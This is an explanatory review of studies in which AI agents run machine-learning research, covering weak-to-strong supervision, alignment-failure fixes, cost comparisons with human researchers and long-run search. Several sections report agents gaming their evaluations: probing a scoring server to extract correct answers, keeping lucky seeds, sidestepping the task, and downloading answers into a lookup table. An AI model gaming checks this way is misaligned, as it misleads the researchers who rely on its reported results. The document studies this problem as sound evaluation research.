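The agents also didn't seem to adapt their data to the base model. Two runs of the same agent shared about 24% of the datasets that either run used, compared with 7% for runs of two different agents. The overlap was no higher when both runs worked on the same base model.

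The harness may matter more here than in the optimizer speedrun, where it made little difference. Wang and colleagues ran one DeepSeek model under three harnesses and measured gains of 4.3 points with Codex, 2.6 with Claude Code and 0.2 with CheetahClaw, each from a single run. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max also scored higher with Codex (19.7%) than with OpenCode, an open-source harness (7.7%).

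Wang and colleagues also estimate how many points are lost by delivering one model instead of five. In 43 of 45 cases, the best round for a subject was not the round with the best average over the visible questions, and the difference averaged 2.0 points. Some of that difference comes from luck in picking the best of five, but the full 2.0 points is about as large as Opus 5's entire gain. PostTrainBench's agents avoided this loss because they could submit a separate model for every target.

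## Where have agents done better than human researchers?

In three studies from 2026, agents outscored the human researchers they were compared with. The humans had much less opportunity to test their ideas than the agents did, and in one study they could not test them at all. Two of the studies are about alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and the third is about teaching a small model mathematics.

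### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model train a strong one. The weak model labels examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learns from those labels without seeing the correct ones. If the strong model just copies its teacher, it ends up no better, but it may already know a good deal about the task, and a good training method can get it to use that knowledge.

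Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. On the main dataset, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

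PGR is the share of the gap closed between the weak teacher's score and the score the same student gets when it trains on correct labels. The higher score is therefore certainly within the student's ability. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about \$18,000 in computing and model calls.

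If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The 0.23 is therefore the result of a week spent tuning published methods. Two good researchers might have done much better if they had spent five months trying to invent a new method, but nobody has run that comparison.

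One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first prompts the untrained student to choose between the two answers, using several wordings and both answer orders. It then estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's predictions with the teacher's labels. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 80%, while the teacher picks B and is right 60% of the time on pairs like this one. The combined probability of A is 73%, so the corrected label favors A. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the correction using the trained student's predictions.

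### Nine starting points

The nine agents each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and finished with lower scores, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost triple the human baseline.

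People wrote the suggestions, so they contributed something to the 0.97. But more detailed human guidance didn't help. In development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps from idea to plan to code. When they could choose their own steps, they tended to test the assumption behind an idea with a small experiment before starting a full training run.

### Does the 0.97 hold elsewhere?

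The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat dataset to mathematics and coding, retuning only the hyperparameters. Anthropic reports that the top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on coding. It relies on the student's own first guesses, which are much weaker for code.

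The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so it's still unknown whether the 0.97 method would work on a large model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get useful opinions out of Sonnet 4, because they only had it choose between A and B in a single token.

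The good result on mathematics makes it unlikely that the 0.97 was mostly luck or cheating, but both were common in the study. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers consult while developing a method. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next one.

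Agents also found ways to get the right labels without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it did not need a teacher. On coding tasks, where the models had to judge whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the program. They also worked out which programs came from the same model and which models were more often right.

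Agents extracted answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction on one example, resubmitting everything and checking whether their PGR rose. A rise meant the new prediction was correct. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and the agents developed their methods on the chat dataset because it was harder to game. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and some of those used on mathematics and coding also worked on test questions from a different source. Trying a method on an entirely new kind of data, as the researchers did with their two methods, is a much better check than changing the source of the questions.

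### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Two of the same researchers, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, later studied a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents trained small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The paper's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made a stronger claim.

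Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, and had about 30 minutes on one H200 processor to train a model with it. The rules barred them from copying the behavior of a stronger model. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes on each of these benchmarks. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47%, but the geometric mean is 33%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't get a good score by improving on only the easiest benchmark. A method also scores zero if the trained model becomes clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

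The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The 28 researchers, who proposed 30 methods in total, averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented each proposal and trained it with three random seeds.

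Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had to choose every part of their methods, including how to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, before seeing any results. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal that passed the capability check scored above zero. A researcher who could run the method even once would have noticed that it didn't work and might have fixed it.

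The agents, by contrast, had about 150 scored attempts per failure, and Chen and colleagues point out that picking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the result. The agents passed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, or about 20 attempts if they made the 150 at a steady pace over 48 hours. They therefore tested roughly 20 methods before beating the best of about four untested human proposals.

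The headline figures for deception exaggerate the agents' lead over humans. Anthropic's chart shows agents closing 85% of the gap and humans closing 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human proposal closed between 60% and just over 70% of the gap.

That proposal, which the human wrote without running any experiments, contained most of the idea behind the agents' best method. Both had the model answer questions without any pressure to lie, then trained it to give the same answers under pressure. The human proposal concentrated on prompts where the model had given in. The agents' method added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting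 everything it read.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents the human proposals as starting points, but the agents did about equally well in 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without. On jailbreaks, giving the five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although vague suggestions had helped in the earlier study. The agents began with a wider range of methods but converged within about 20 attempts. All runs included a literature review, so the human ideas may have added little that the agents couldn't find themselves.

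### What the safety gains cost

The improvements carried over to new settings better than those in the weak-to-strong study. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behavior in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one model generates conversations to provoke another into misbehaving.

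Using several benchmarks seems essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is processing), the winning method closed 71% of the gap. It widened the gap by 12% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and closed 2% of it on a third.

Anthropic's summary overstates the result when it says the fixes work without degrading the models' capabilities. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, because the test had only 200 prompts and could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the methods had no real effect, it would be very unlikely for all ten scores to fall. The chance would be about 1 in 1,000 if the results were independent,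 although they share prompts and some models.

Anthropic also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent 60 hours improving it and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model, using only about 2,400 training examples. Of these results, this is the closest to a comparison with a professional team's finished work, but the agent was optimising for the same ten failures that decided its score. The developers had to consider many other failures, as well as how the model would behave after further training.

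### Five hundred ideas for teaching mathematics

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that generates and tests research ideas in bulk. A language model writes a batch of ideas in plain English. For each idea, a coding model drafts ten versions of the code changes in parallel and gets up to two chances to repair any that don't fit the existing program. The system runs the first version that fits and records its score.

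The search then tries 500 ideas in ten batches of 50. The ideas in the first batch are all new. In the second, half are variations made by combining earlier ideas that beat the baseline. For the other half, the model gets a random sample of earlier ideas and has to come up with something completely different. Later batches contain more variations and fewer new ideas.

The task was to improve GRPO training for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model within a fixed training time. The original code reached 48.0% accuracy on a validation set, and the best idea from the search reached 69.4%. The "best human expert" reached 68.8%, so the search closed 103% of the gap between the original code and the human result.

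This expert was the top student on the leaderboard of a graduate course at Stanford that set the same task as an assignment. Coming first among many students is an achievement, but a student with other coursework presumably had neither the time nor the processors to try 500 ideas. The lead over this student is also only 0.6 points, which is less than the standard error of a score near 69%, about 0.65 points even on a validation set of 5,000 questions.

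Of the three models that Si and colleagues tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the student. It found that a simpler algorithm worked better here than GRPO. It removed two parts of GRPO, one that corrects for changes in the model since the model wrote its attempts and one that limits the size of each correction, then carefully tuned the hyperparameters. The best ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 scored 61.6% and 60.0%. Si and colleagues didn't test whether any of the ideas help on other datasets or larger models.

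### Cheap attempts and a score to check them

All three tasks are scored automatically and use models small enough for an agent to test an idea within a couple of hours. This lets agents make up for poor ideas by trying many of them. But automatic scoring alone isn't enough to put agents ahead. Epoch's agents also had it when they tried to match SDPO, and the best got only 15% of the way.

Much of the difference comes from the strength of the human work used for comparison. SDPO was a finished and unusually successful research project, while the agents here competed against a week of tuning, proposals that nobody had tested, and a course assignment. In Si and colleagues' study, the system that narrowly beat the student also attempted a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. It needed 19.7 minutes, compared with a human record of 2.1 minutes that came out of a long open contest.

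The agents' results still matter even if the comparison was unfair, because cheap attempts are a real advantage. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers \$150 an hour, so an eight-hour proposal cost \$1,200. An agent costs about \$4 an hour in model calls, so five agents working for 48 hours cost \$960, plus the cost of the processors. A company that wants to fix sycophancy and has a good way to measure it will get more from the agents. A test of who is better at the research itself would have to give the humans the same evaluator, processors and two days.

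Much of alignment research has no such evaluator. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that on tasks that are hard to supervise, agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe. The weak-to-strong study gives this worry some support. Its researchers had a clear score and had worked hard to make it difficult to game, but the agents still found ways to game it that none of the researchers had expected.

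## What do more time, compute and parallel runs buy?

METR's 2024 benchmark, RE-Bench, gives people and agents the same tasks, machines and time. Its seven research-engineering tasks include speeding up a kernel and fine-tuning a small model. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The starting code scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1, so a score is the share of the gap between them that an attempt closes.

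With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. When both groups split 32 hours across separate attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

Models have since improved a lot on these tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates from METR's later run logs. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the 2024 models, passed 1% of the time, GPT-5 passed 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97%. GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25%, less than the older GPT-5. The lab lists neither the pass mark nor the time limit, so these rates don't show whether Opus 4.6 would beat an expert over 32 hours.

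According to joelbkr in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR staff expected the 2024 models' best score to level off quickly as they added attempts, but it kept rising. The score from a single attempt did level off when that attempt ran longer.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget above which human researchers achieve more improvement than an agent for the same money. To find it, METR plots improvement against dollars spent instead of hours, with one curve for the agent and one for the humans. The agent's curve usually rises quickly and then flattens, while the human curve keeps climbing, and the horizon is the point where they cross.

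METR estimated how much human work goes into improving the record on the timed NanoGPT speedrun. Two prolific contestants estimated that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% speedup, had taken them about 142 hours. Combined with a language model's estimates for other records, their figures suggested around 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or roughly \$2,500 at \$150 an hour.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of \$3,300. At \$2,500 per 1% gain, a human would be expected to gain 1.3% with that money, and the agent had gained the same amount after spending it. By the end of its run, which cost up to \$10,000, the agent had gained about 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% with \$10,000. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of \$2,300, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than these.

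The result depends heavily on the assumed human cost, so METR also tried a lower and a higher estimate. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the speedup at which the curves cross.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speedup there | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$120 | 0.12% | \$160 | 0.16% |
| \$2,500 | \$3,300 | 1.3% | \$2,300 | 0.9% |
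| \$10,000 | \$14,400 | 1.4% | \$9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that the speedup at the crossing should be fairly stable even if the estimate of human cost is wrong. That holds between the middle and bottom rows, because the agents' curves are nearly flat by then, but not in the top row, where people overtake the agents almost immediately.

METR acknowledges other problems. The human estimate leaves out the research behind ideas that contestants took from papers. The agents' harness was wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The starting code already contained some agents' improvements, which probably left less for other agents to find. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because the rest came from brittle tuning. The method measures agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might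 beat both curves.

### Why not run the agent twice?

If an agent beats a human at \$1,000, it seems we could run it ten times and beat the human at \$10,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this fails. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A human can reach all of them, slowly, while an agent can reach only the low ones, but picks them fast. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then:

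share left = λ × e^(−agent effort − human effort) + (1 − λ) × e^(−human effort)

In this model, more effort only helps an agent find improvements that are already within its reach. Suppose 30% of all possible improvements are within reach, and each run finds 80% of the reachable ones that remain. The agent will have found 24% of all improvements after one run and 28.8% after two, but it can't exceed 30% however many more runs it gets.

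The model also explains why the same agent looks strong on code that has had little optimisation and weak against a record that has already been heavily optimised. Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of what an agent could contribute to well-optimised code as of March 2026, equivalent to about a week and about a month of professional work, so the figure is very loose. Under either estimate, they say, running the agent twice doesn't double the contribution.

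Claude Fable 5 kept finding improvements to its NanoGPT optimizer for almost nine days, though far more slowly after the first day, so assuming a fixed limit on what an agent can achieve is a simplification. Extra money can also be spent on a longer run, more runs, or bigger experiments within a run.

### One long run

The great advantage of a long run over a fresh start is that it can build on its own discoveries, but agents often fail to do this. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel-optimisation run under CORAL, a system whose agents each keep one long conversation. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, and the run continued to a billion. The agents kept declaring their programs optimal, and 98% of the last 1,500 sessions made no tool calls. Restarting the agents didn't help because CORAL resumed the conversations in which they had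 decided to stop.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues built a system whose harness stores every candidate program and its measured score but discards the agents' conversations. An "Advisor" agent reads a fresh summary of these records and gives each "Worker" agent an experiment to run. Each Worker sees its assignment, its current program and feedback on its last trial, but not the other Workers' history.

On a kernel task where fewer processor cycles are better, this system averaged 1,112 cycles after a billion tokens. The best of three rival systems averaged 1,276, which this system had reached after 68 million tokens. Letting Workers read the whole history made the result 5–11 cycles worse over 100 million tokens and 224 cycles worse over a full billion-token run.

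That last comparison used a single run without the restriction, and none of the tasks involved training a model. The experiments changed only what the agents could see at each step and didn't directly test whether wiping the conversation helped. Still, the same clutter could plausibly hinder an agent doing model-training research, since its history also fills up with failed runs.

*When Agents Slow Down* compares long sessions with starting again several times and keeping the best attempt. If we make n independent attempts and someone else makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so we win with probability n / (n + m). With ten times as many attempts, we win 10 times out of 11. Each tenfold increase in budget therefore adds 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to turn win rates into ratings.

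*When Agents Slow Down* measures four agents against that standard on 14 problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents initially improved by more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing was better than starting again. At the largest budgets, all of them had fallen below that rate overall. They were still finding better solutions, but fresh attempts would have used the tokens better.

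One possible explanation is that an agent commits early to an approach and then only refines it. If that approach is mediocre, ten times the effort won't make up for it. Human contestants on similar programming problems, by contrast, gained more from each doubling of time than from the previous one. This comparison somewhat overstates people's gains because it uses the top 50 finishers in each contest, who are disproportionately the ones whose late ideas worked.

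### Many runs with the best one kept

Splitting a budget across sessions lets an agent try several approaches, but if the sessions are too short, it loses the benefit of building on earlier work. In *When Agents Slow Down*, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 Elo points on a shape-packing problem (a win rate of about 82%) and ten short sessions by 355 points (about 89%). Elo measures how often one option wins, not by how much. The paper's method for predicting the best number of sessions divides the total budget by 38 million tokens and rounds down, which gives two here, though the paper reports three.

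The gain from extra runs depends on how much the runs differ. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 long research tasks and found that results varied substantially between runs, so trying again can often improve the best result. But when attempts are similar, the best result improves slowly as more are added, and independent runs waste effort rediscovering the same things.

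*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured this waste. Its system runs eight agents on eight processors and keeps a shared pool of solutions. When an agent becomes free, it takes a solution from the pool, favoring the better ones, and tries to improve it or combine it with another. The tests are 30 past contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The score is the percentile rank, which is the percentage of other entrants the agent beats.

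| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| Full system with Gemini 3.0 Pro | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.0, one processor | 41.3% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3.0, eight processors, no shared pool | 54.7% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.0, agents score their own work | 43.4% | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Each figure has a standard error of three to four points. With the shared pool, eight processors gained four points between 24 and 72 hours. Without it, they gained barely a point and finished almost 11 points lower, about level with a single processor that had a pool.

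This fits with the results on stateless agents. AIRA2's agents inherit programs and scores from one another, but each starts its attempt with a fresh conversation. Only the programs and their scores seem worth carrying forward.

### Choosing the winner

In the bottom row of the table, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own results. This made the scores unreliable, and two extra days produced no improvement. In the full system, the agents train on 80% of the labelled data. The harness keeps the rest hidden, using 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final winner.

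Hambardzumyan and colleagues think noise caused the lack of progress. Previous researchers had blamed overfitting, in which solutions become too specialised to the validation data. But when Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the hidden data in advance, choosing the winning solution using the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it using unseen data.

Noisy measurement makes a large search less useful and exaggerates its gains. Suppose ten runs produce methods whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of one point, and we measure each with random error that has a standard deviation of three points. The highest measured score will be about 4.9 points above average, but the method itself will be only about 0.5 points better than average. With a hundred runs, the apparent gain rises to about 7.9 points and the true gain to only 0.8, so most of the increase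 is measurement error.

Cheating causes a worse problem when runs are chosen by score alone, because a run that cheats may well get the highest score. If one run in 20 finds a way to cheat, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 30 runs will. When AIRA2 worked for about 72 hours on each task in AIRS-Bench, it beat the best published result on 11 of 20 tasks. An audit found integrity problems in five of the 11. On a set of financial questions, the agent had downloaded the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score.

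RE-Bench avoided some of this difficulty because agents could usually see their real score as they worked, so they could easily pick their best attempt. In most research, the final measurement is expensive or comes much later, so the agent has to pick an attempt using a proxy for that measurement.

### Bigger experiments

Extra compute can also go into each experiment, by training for longer, using a larger model or repeating a test. This sometimes shows that an idea works after it first appeared to fail. In a Kaggle contest on predicting molecular properties, AIRA2 added a second prediction task to its model and the score fell. The agent found that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours available and that the model was still improving. It trained a larger model for longer and reached bronze-medal level, then gold after further changes. A search that dropped every change that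 lowered the score would have discarded the second task.

The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. In the NanoGPT optimizer contest, where the loss varies by about 0.0013 between seeds, averaging four runs reduces the error to about 0.00065, and averaging 16 reduces it to about 0.0003. An agent that runs every idea 16 times will rarely be misled by noise, but it can test only a sixteenth as many ideas as it could by running each one once.

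More processors don't help much if the agent has no good ideas to test. METR gave each of its speedrun agents 32 H100s, and the agents spent much of their effort adjusting hyperparameters. One of the human contestants told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," even though this contestant had worked mostly on single processors.

### From four hours to several weeks

We can't reliably extrapolate from results at four or twelve hours to results at several weeks. More time would probably help somewhat, though each extra hour would usually help less. The size of the gain, and whether the agent would still be ahead of a person or another agent, are much harder to predict.

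A larger budget can reverse the ranking of systems. On four large programming tasks, the stateless system trailed the best competing system after 175 million tokens but led on all four after 700 million, although each result came from one run. A larger budget can also change how much a design feature helps. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol worked through a series of related tasks, either keeping its experience or starting afresh each time. As the time limit per task rose from 15 to 60 minutes, experience gave it a bigger head start but made less difference to the final result.

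The start of a long run also differs from a short run. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares runs whose instructions were nearly identical apart from the time limit. The agent's scores at the same elapsed time differed considerably with the limit it had been given, which suggests that it planned its exploration around the deadline. Measuring what an agent can do in a week therefore requires giving it that time limit at the start.

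The best case for extrapolation is AIRA2, whose results follow a smooth curve. For N agents working for t hours, Hambardzumyan and colleagues fit the percentile rank P with this formula:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The constants α, γ and β are fitted to the data, and the published values work with base-10 logarithms. For eight agents with Gemini 3.0, the formula gives 78% at 72 hours, 80% after a week and 83% after four weeks. But it assumes that performance would eventually approach 100%, so it can't show whether performance would level off below that. It is also less accurate for the newer Gemini 3.1. Using constants fitted to runs with one or two agents, it predicts that eight agents would gain 4.5 points between 24 and 72 hours, but they gained only 1.6.

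AI4AI-Bench gives a rough idea of how much nearly five days of separate attempts might improve results on training algorithms. Its 29 configurations had a combined 116 hours per task, and taking the best result on each task only raised the share of the gap closed from 21% to 27%. A single agent that built on its own results for five days might have done better, but nobody has tested this.

A better model can help more than a lot of extra time. AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 reached 71.7% in three hours, almost exactly what it had reached with Gemini 3.0 in 24 hours. Some of the gain may come from the newer model having memorized more published Kaggle solutions. But if agents mostly run out of improvements they can make, as Cunningham and Shetty suggest, then progress over the next few weeks depends less on how long the current agent runs than on whether a stronger one replaces it.

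## Do agents redesign the training method or only tune it?

Agents mostly tune the training method. In over half of the AI4AI-Bench submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, the agent did not change how the model learns. When agents did redesign a method, they usually relied on techniques people had already published.

### Eight kinds of change

Chi and colleagues had a language model read the code from 280 attempts, which cover every model they tested except Kimi K3, and sort the changes into eight kinds. Four kinds affect only how the run goes:

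- how long training lasts and how often it saves the model
- hyperparameters
- which saved version of the model to keep
- how many trainable weights to attach to the model, and where

The other four affect how the model learns:

- the loss that training tries to reduce
- the supervision, for example showing the model correct moves where the original method only rewarded solved boards
- the update rule
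- the training data

The classifier found no change it could categorize in 17 submissions. In 141 of the remaining 263, the agent changed only how the training run was carried out. In the other 122, it changed how the model learns, including the loss in 87, the supervision in 66 and the data in 21.

The most common change by far was to the length of training or the saving schedule, which agents altered in 253 submissions (96%). The instructions told them to write a recipe that makes good use of the twelve-hour limit, so this doesn't show that they preferred easy changes. The learning category also includes changes to data, which Chi and colleagues elsewhere treat as a separate layer from the algorithm. If the 21 submissions with new data changed nothing else about learning, only 101 changed the algorithm.

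### Do changes to learning raise the score?

The 122 submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and the 141 that didn't averaged 0.126. The original code scores 0.1 on this scale, so the first group closed roughly 14% of the gap to the optimum and the second roughly 3%. The difference between the averages is more than four times its standard error, so it's very unlikely to be due to chance.

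This still doesn't prove that changing the learning method caused the higher scores. Chi and colleagues point out that the stronger systems made such changes more often and might have scored higher anyway. The same ordering holds within four of the five models, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model at high reasoning effort may be both more ambitious and more careful.

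The mix of tasks is a bigger problem. Without Sokoban, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128, so the difference falls by almost half. Pruning could account for much of the rest, because its scores were unusually high and fine-tuning the pruned model changes how it learns. Suppose all 28 pruning attempts were on the learning side, and its other submissions scored only 0.124, the average on the remaining eight tasks. The learning side's average would still be between 0.17 and 0.19. That assumption about pruning is extreme, but it shows why comparing submissions within each task would give much better evidence.

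The labels are also uncertain, because they come from a language model and Chi and colleagues report no check on them. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar nine-category scheme by having a keyword-based program and a language model label the same 200 edits. Their agreement was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random labelling errors in AI4AI-Bench would make the two groups look more alike than they are. But if the classifier tends to put ambitious-looking code on the learning side, the errors could exaggerate the difference between the groups.

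### What reasoning effort buys

The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest. The mean score rose from 0.094, slightly worse than the original code, to 0.196, which closes about 11% of the gap. Only the three GPT-5.6 models offer the lowest setting, so these figures partly compare different models. But the mean score for those three alone rose from 0.094 to 0.204, so the mix of models doesn't explain the improvement.

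Chi and colleagues think that higher effort makes agents more willing to attempt the changes that improve results, rather than better at making them. This is plausible, but higher effort also took the median GPT-5.6 session from 4 evaluations to 16, from 18 edited lines to 246, and from \$1.69 to \$34.60. An agent that runs four times as many evaluations has more results to choose from, even if its ideas are no bolder.

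Agents at high effort also failed less often. Six of the 30 GPT-5.6 attempts at the lowest setting produced no usable model, compared with one of 30 at the highest. If we give each failed attempt the 0.1 that the original code would have earned, the rise in the mean score shrinks from 0.110 to 0.093. Sokoban has a larger effect on the rise, since without it the three models' average increases only from 0.097 to 0.153.

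Claude Opus 5 didn't follow the pattern. It averaged 0.28 over its three lower settings and 0.21 over its two highest, mainly because it solved every Sokoban board at the lower settings but fewer than a quarter at the two highest.

### Three ambitious submissions

Chi and colleagues describe three submissions in which the agent changed what kind of problem it was solving.

On the pruning task, one agent replaced the supplied single-pass method with three stages. It first used a different rule to choose which weights to remove and adjusted the surviving weights. It then trained each layer of the pruned model to imitate the same layer of the original. Finally, it fine-tuned the whole pruned model for 666 steps to match the original model's predictions, while keeping the removed weights at zero. This lowered perplexity from 53.4 to just over 13.

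The agent's first attempt had a perplexity of 572, far worse than the supplied code's. The agent traced this to a bug in which one step overwrote the input to the first layer, so the pruning code read data from the last layer instead. Finding a bug like this takes skill, and an agent that trusted its first result would have dropped a good idea. But distillation from the original model and fine-tuning after pruning are both standard techniques.

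On the weight-averaging task, the supplied code gives all 72 image classifiers an equal share in the average. One agent treated the 72 shares as numbers to optimise. Testing a single combination took about 190 seconds, so the agent first made testing faster. It packed the weights of all 72 models into one matrix in the processor's memory, so that a single multiplication could produce any combination, and it prepared the test images in advance. Each test then took 0.38 seconds, about 500 times faster.

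The agent compared five methods on its 2,000 proxy images. Averaging all the models equally got 68.80% right, below the best single model at 69.35%. Averaging only the most accurate models got 69.45%. A "greedy soup", which adds models one at a time and keeps each one that helps, got 70.25%. Using gradient descent to learn each model's share of the average got 70.20%, one image fewer. Greedy soup is a published technique, so the agent's more elaborate method of learning the shares only matched an existing one.

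On Sokoban, the agents with perfect scores trained the model to copy optimal moves instead of using reinforcement learning. A model trained only on perfect play may not recover from a mistake, so one agent added DAGGER, an established method for this problem. DAGGER lets the model play, labels the positions it reaches with the right move, and trains on those too.

None of the three is a new training method. The agents did well to recognize that the supplied method didn't suit the task, choose one that suited it better and get it working, much as a good engineer would. This helped a great deal on Sokoban and pruning.

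### Karpathy's agent against older search algorithms

If agents mostly tune, we can compare them with algorithms that only tune. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using autoresearch, the small training program and agent loop that Karpathy released.

TPE and CMA-ES are two of the classical algorithms, and neither uses any knowledge about language models. TPE models where good and bad settings have appeared so far and proposes new settings that look more like the good ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution based on which settings worked best.

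Ferreira and colleagues automatically extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's program, including the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates, and set the allowed ranges by hand. The classical algorithms could change only these 14 hyperparameters, while the code-editing agent could rewrite the whole training file. Each method got 24 hours of training time on one H200, in five-minute trials, and ran three times with different seeds.

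The score is bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Karpathy's starting settings score about 0.991. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three seeds.

| Method | What it could change | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Qwen3.5-27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
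| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
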